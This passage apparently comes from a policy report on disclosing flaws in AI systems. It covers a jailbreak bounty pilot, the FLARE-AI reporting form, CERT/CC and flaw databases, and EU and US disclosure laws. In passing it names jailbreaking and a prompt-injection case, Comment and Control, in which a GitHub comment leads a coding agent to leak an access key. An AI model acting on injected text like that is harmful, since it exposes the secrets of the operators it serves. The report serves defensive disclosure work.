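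In the pilot, such reports took a lot of work to judge because each contained a scientific argument and needed something like a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had demonstrated one example of a known type of failure instead of a systematic problem. In response, the judges introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples and offered $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect the $50 prizes, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

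The reports also led to the discovery that the organisers had connected WildGuard, OLMo's filter for harmful answers, more permissively than the judges expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer itself. Participants could not see this setting. McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation must describe the whole system, not just the model. This also applies to coding agents, whose worst flaws have often been in the permissions and filters around the model.

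The pilot is weaker evidence about the three kinds of case in this report. Most participants tried to get harmful text out of the model, so few of them reported anything like a stolen key or a broken network filter. Ombudspeople were there to help participants, but the vendor's staff and their safety partners judged the reports, so the pilot was not a strong test of an independent panel. A successful report led only to a change in the documentation, which existing users may miss, just as they may miss Anthropic's warning after Comment and Control.

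### One report for many recipients

A flaw in one company's model often works on others, but whoever finds it has to work out which companies to tell and fill in a separate form for each. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and many co-authors, proposed a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that protect finders from legal action, and a shared Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone it concerns. HackerOne, a bounty platform, joined the call for standard reports and legal protection, and its competitor Bugcrowd called the proposed centre "a brilliant idea". Both companies have a financial interest in such proposals because they earn money from organised flaw reporting.

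Some of the same researchers have since built a version of the form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither the CFE list nor its panel is among the 12 systems, which suggests the 2024 proposal had not become a prominent channel.

A finder who uses FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the finder to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report has up to 30.

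The software then produces a file that both people and programs can read, and suggests recipients based on the products in the report. Recipients can include AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and flaw databases. The finder can send the file to any of them or keep it private. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly than Cattell's group does, as behaviour that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A vendor therefore can't stop behaviour from counting as a flaw by leaving it out of a model card. If a stranger can get a project's access key by writing a comment, that violates an implicit policy regardless of what is in the card.

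This would have suited Comment and Control, an attack that affected products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The finder could have used one submission to report it to all three vendors and to a coordinator with no product to protect. But FLARE-AI does not send reports to operators or publish them itself. The finder also can't know the first fixed version while the vendor is still working on the fix, so someone has to add that later.

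FLARE-AI's creators asked security researchers to try early versions on real flaws the researchers had already found, then corrected confusing terms and added missing options. These tests are evidence that people can complete the form, but the creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. In June 2026 they offered a working demonstration and described several organisations' commitments to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

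### The coordinators and databases already operating

Longpre and colleagues' survey shows how differently existing systems handle reports. The table gives a selection from their comparison, mostly dating from July 2025 to January 2026. The last column shows whether a route to publication exists, but not its conditions. Anthropic, for example, has a route but asks finders to wait for its written permission.

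| System | Products covered | Required fields | Total fields | Passes reports on | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Any | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes |
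| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Any | 7 | 19 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | No |

CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that introduced the 45-day deadline in 2000, is the most useful of these for a finder whose vendor refuses to act. It can approach several vendors at once and publish its own notice. In 2019 it published a vulnerability note after a security company, Skylight Cyber, found a way past the machine-learning model in Cylance's antivirus software. Operators could therefore learn about the flaw even though, according to Cattell and colleagues, it never received a CVE ID.

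Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes how CERT/CC will handle reports from FLARE-AI. The reports enter VINCE, CERT/CC's existing coordination platform. Staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI security incident team review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build a vendor's product into their own). This is the closest thing in operation to the coordination centre that Longpre's group proposed in 2025. The staff still decide which reports deserve action, and they can't order a vendor to publish an advisory.

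CERT/CC's experience also suggests that AI is less unusual than some of the proposals imply. CERT/CC compiled a list of disclosure problems for internet-connected devices such as cameras, and later broadened it after concluding that many of the same problems affected AI and other networked systems. A new database won't solve problems that device makers have had for years, such as having no security contact.

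AVID collects reports of AI failures in security, ethics and performance. It publishes its entries but doesn't pass reports on to the affected vendors. MITRE's system, named after MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, shares reports with other organisations but offers no route to public disclosure, so an operator outside those organisations might not hear about the flaws.

AIID mostly collects incidents that have appeared in the news, so a flaw that nobody has publicised is unlikely to reach it. The gap in Copilot's audit log has an entry only because its finder wrote about it. By the end of 2024 AIID held 1,130 incidents, according to Piao and colleagues, but that total includes many kinds of harm other than security flaws, so it is a poor guide to how many flaws operators could look up there. Longpre and colleagues give no totals for AVID or MITRE's system.

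The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has planned a CNA for AI agents. Specialists in agents might judge flaws more consistently than a general CNA of last resort with a long queue. But under the CVE rules, a vendor that is itself a CNA, as Anthropic now is, would normally still decide first on flaws in its own products. If the vendor refused to issue a CVE record, the new CNA could publish one, but it could not make the vendor notify its customers.

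### Two duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) turns recommendations into legal duties. It covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. Longpre and colleagues cite the act's requirement that manufacturers have a process for coordinated disclosure, but two other requirements matter more to operators.

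| | Reporting exploited flaws | Publishing fixed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Article 14 | Annex I, Part II, point 4 |
| Applies from | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027 |
| Trigger | The manufacturer learns that attackers are using the flaw | A security update is available |
| Who must hear | A national response team, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and affected users | The public |
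| Products sold before 11 December 2027 | Covered | Covered only after a substantial modification |

Under Article 14, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do. If it fails to tell them in time, the national response team may do so. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

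However, the duty applies only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The act's recitals exclude flaws that people find through good-faith testing. Guan, Korman and OX Security reported tests, so their findings alone would not have triggered the duty. Operators who never hear about a flaw don't check their logs for attacks, so the manufacturer may never receive the evidence that would oblige it to warn them.

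The duty that starts in December 2027 comes much closer to what operators need. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its impact and severity, the affected product, and advice on how to remedy it. The duty covers flaws of any severity, including those that the manufacturer's own staff found. A code change that "anyone can view" would not satisfy it on its own.

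In justified cases, the manufacturer may delay publication if the risks of publishing outweigh the benefits, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. This compromise is sensible and consistent with the research on older software.

It is less clear how the act applies to hosted services. It covers data processing on the manufacturer's machines if the manufacturer is responsible for that software and the product would lose one of its functions without it. A desktop program that sends each request to its maker's own model could easily meet this test. A service that customers reach only through a website may not count as a product. Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, covers many cloud providers but requires them to report only significant incidents. A provider could therefore fix an unexploited flaw in a purely hosted AI service without having to announce it under either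 law.

The manufacturer's duties do not cover open-source projects that nobody supplies commercially, and foundations that support open-source software have lighter duties. These exceptions matter for MCP because Anthropic has donated it to a foundation, but a company that sells a product containing MCP would still be responsible for that product.

### Incident laws in the EU and the United States

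Several other laws require companies to report AI incidents, generally to a government office. These laws define an incident as serious harm, not as a flaw that might cause it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Coding agents are not normally high-risk under the act, so Article 73 would rarely cover a stolen key even after those dates.

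Since August 2025, a separate rule, Article 55, has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Some developers of coding agents come under this rule, but it has the same high threshold for reporting and doesn't require them to tell customers.

The United States has no general federal law that requires an AI vendor to publish a security flaw after fixing it. Cattell and colleagues note that civilian agencies and many federal contractors must have a vulnerability disclosure policy, and that the Food and Drug Administration includes coordinated disclosure in its guidance for medical devices. These measures give people who find flaws someone to contact, which would help with the 36 per cent of AI vendors that have no reporting channel, but they would not have required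 a public notice in any of the cases in this report.

Federal securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rules are meant for investors, and a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited would seldom qualify. Consumer law might also apply if a company advertised a safeguard that it knew was broken. But that would depend on what the company had claimed and when it knew, so operators could not rely on consumer law for routine notices.

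California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law covers catastrophic risk, physical injury and loss of control over a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public receives an anonymised annual summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting similar incidents, but neither law covers a case where a comment on GitHub causes an agent to leak a password.

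### The three kinds of case under each scheme

The table shows whether each scheme would have made the vendor tell operators if it had applied at the time. The unannounced bounty is Comment and Control, the silent fixes are those in Claude Code's network filter and Copilot's audit log, and the refused design flaw is MCP's start command. The legal answers are interpretations of the texts, not decisions by a court or regulator.

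| Scheme | Unannounced bounty | Silent fix | Refused design flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Only if the flaw contradicted the vendor's card | Only after an outside report | No, though the card should list the risk |
| FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | No, but CERT/CC could warn the public | No, but CERT/CC could if a finder reported the flaw | No, but CERT/CC could warn the public |
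| AVID, AIID and MITRE's system | No | No | No |
| A CNA for agents | No, but it could publish a CVE record | No, but it could publish a CVE record | No, but it could publish records for affected products |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaws | No, without evidence of an attack | No, without evidence of an attack | No, without evidence of an attack |
| Cyber Resilience Act, fixed flaws | Probably for tools that users install | Yes for Claude Code, unclear for Copilot | No, because there is no fix |
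| EU AI Act and state incident laws | No | No | No |

The Cyber Resilience Act would have helped most clearly with the silent fixes in Claude Code, because Anthropic distributes Claude Code to customers, the flaws were ordinary defects, and each had a security update. For the hostname flaw, Anthropic would have had to publish the affected product, the severity and what users should do. Anthropic says its own staff found that flaw and no outsider had yet reported it, so none of the voluntary schemes would have helped in March 2026.

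It is less certain whether the act covers the flaw in Copilot's audit log. Microsoft could argue that the repair was made entirely on its own servers, while a regulator could reply that Copilot is a function of the Office programs that customers install. They could also dispute whether a missing log entry is a vulnerability. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", and an employee hiding the theft of documents seems to fit that fairly well.

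Whether the act's publication duty would have applied in the bounty cases depends on what counts as a fix. Anthropic blocked one command and added a warning to its documentation. If that was a security update, the duty would have applied. If Anthropic argued that the underlying flaw remained unfixed, the duty might not have started, even though operators needed the warning more. The act separately requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities without delay, so a company could not safely rely on this argument for long. For GitHub's Copilot Agent, the answer also depends on whether the act covers hosted agents.

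No scheme in the table would have required Anthropic to announce MCP's start command as a flaw while the company considered it a secure default. Two other parts of the Cyber Resilience Act might help operators from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products with a secure default configuration, and Annex II will require them to tell users about foreseeable uses that could create significant cybersecurity risks. A company that sold a tool with an MCP settings page open to strangers would have trouble meeting either requirement. Annex II suits architectural risks unusually well because manufacturers must warn users whether or not a fix exists.

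### Objections to more reporting

One objection to FLARE-AI is that there are already too many places to report a flaw. Longpre and colleagues reply that it connects the existing systems rather than competing with them. That answers the objection well for finders, who fill in one form instead of several, but less well for operators, who might have to check AVID, AIID and CERT/CC as well as the CVE list.

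The security company Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* for building new AI standards into the CVE Program and other trusted frameworks. This seems the better approach for flaws in identifiable products, but a separate database makes more sense for biased or false answers, which the CVE Program does not cover. Longpre and colleagues understate how much the CVE Program already covers AI flaws. They report that only two CVE records concern machine learning, a figure Cattell's group gave in 2024, but EchoLeak and the flaws in coding agents have since received CVE IDs, and even the narrowest count of AI records is higher than two.

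Vendors also have reason to worry that FLARE-AI could increase their workload. A finder can send a report to ten recipients with little more effort than to one, but ten teams then have to read it. Security researchers who tested the form warned that slightly different versions of the same prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises similar reports. Better forms can also save time by collecting the details developers need. Developers told Longpre's group that they need to know which version of a model the finder used and whether it ran on a website, through an API or inside another company's product, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name.

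The Cyber Resilience Act's publication duty creates a different burden, since a company that fixes hundreds of minor flaws may have to describe them all. Operators could miss an important notice among the trivial ones. The severity information the act requires should help them sort the notices, if the ratings are more reliable than the 1.8 rating for Claude Code's empty-list flaw.

The most serious objection is that reports about unfixed flaws show attackers what to exploit. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising such information would create a target. FLARE-AI does not store reports, so it has no central database for an attacker to steal, but every recipient gets a copy. If 20 recipients each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. A finder can reduce this risk by choosing fewer recipients. FLARE-AI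 is also designed to send the technical details to developers but only the public information to incident databases.

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act also gives governments sensitive information, sometimes before a fix exists. At least one attacker already knows about the flaws in those reports, which weakens the case for keeping them from defenders. In exceptional circumstances, the national response team that first receives a report may delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries. The objection is weaker against the duty to publish fixed flaws, because users can install the fix by then and a capable attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the update.
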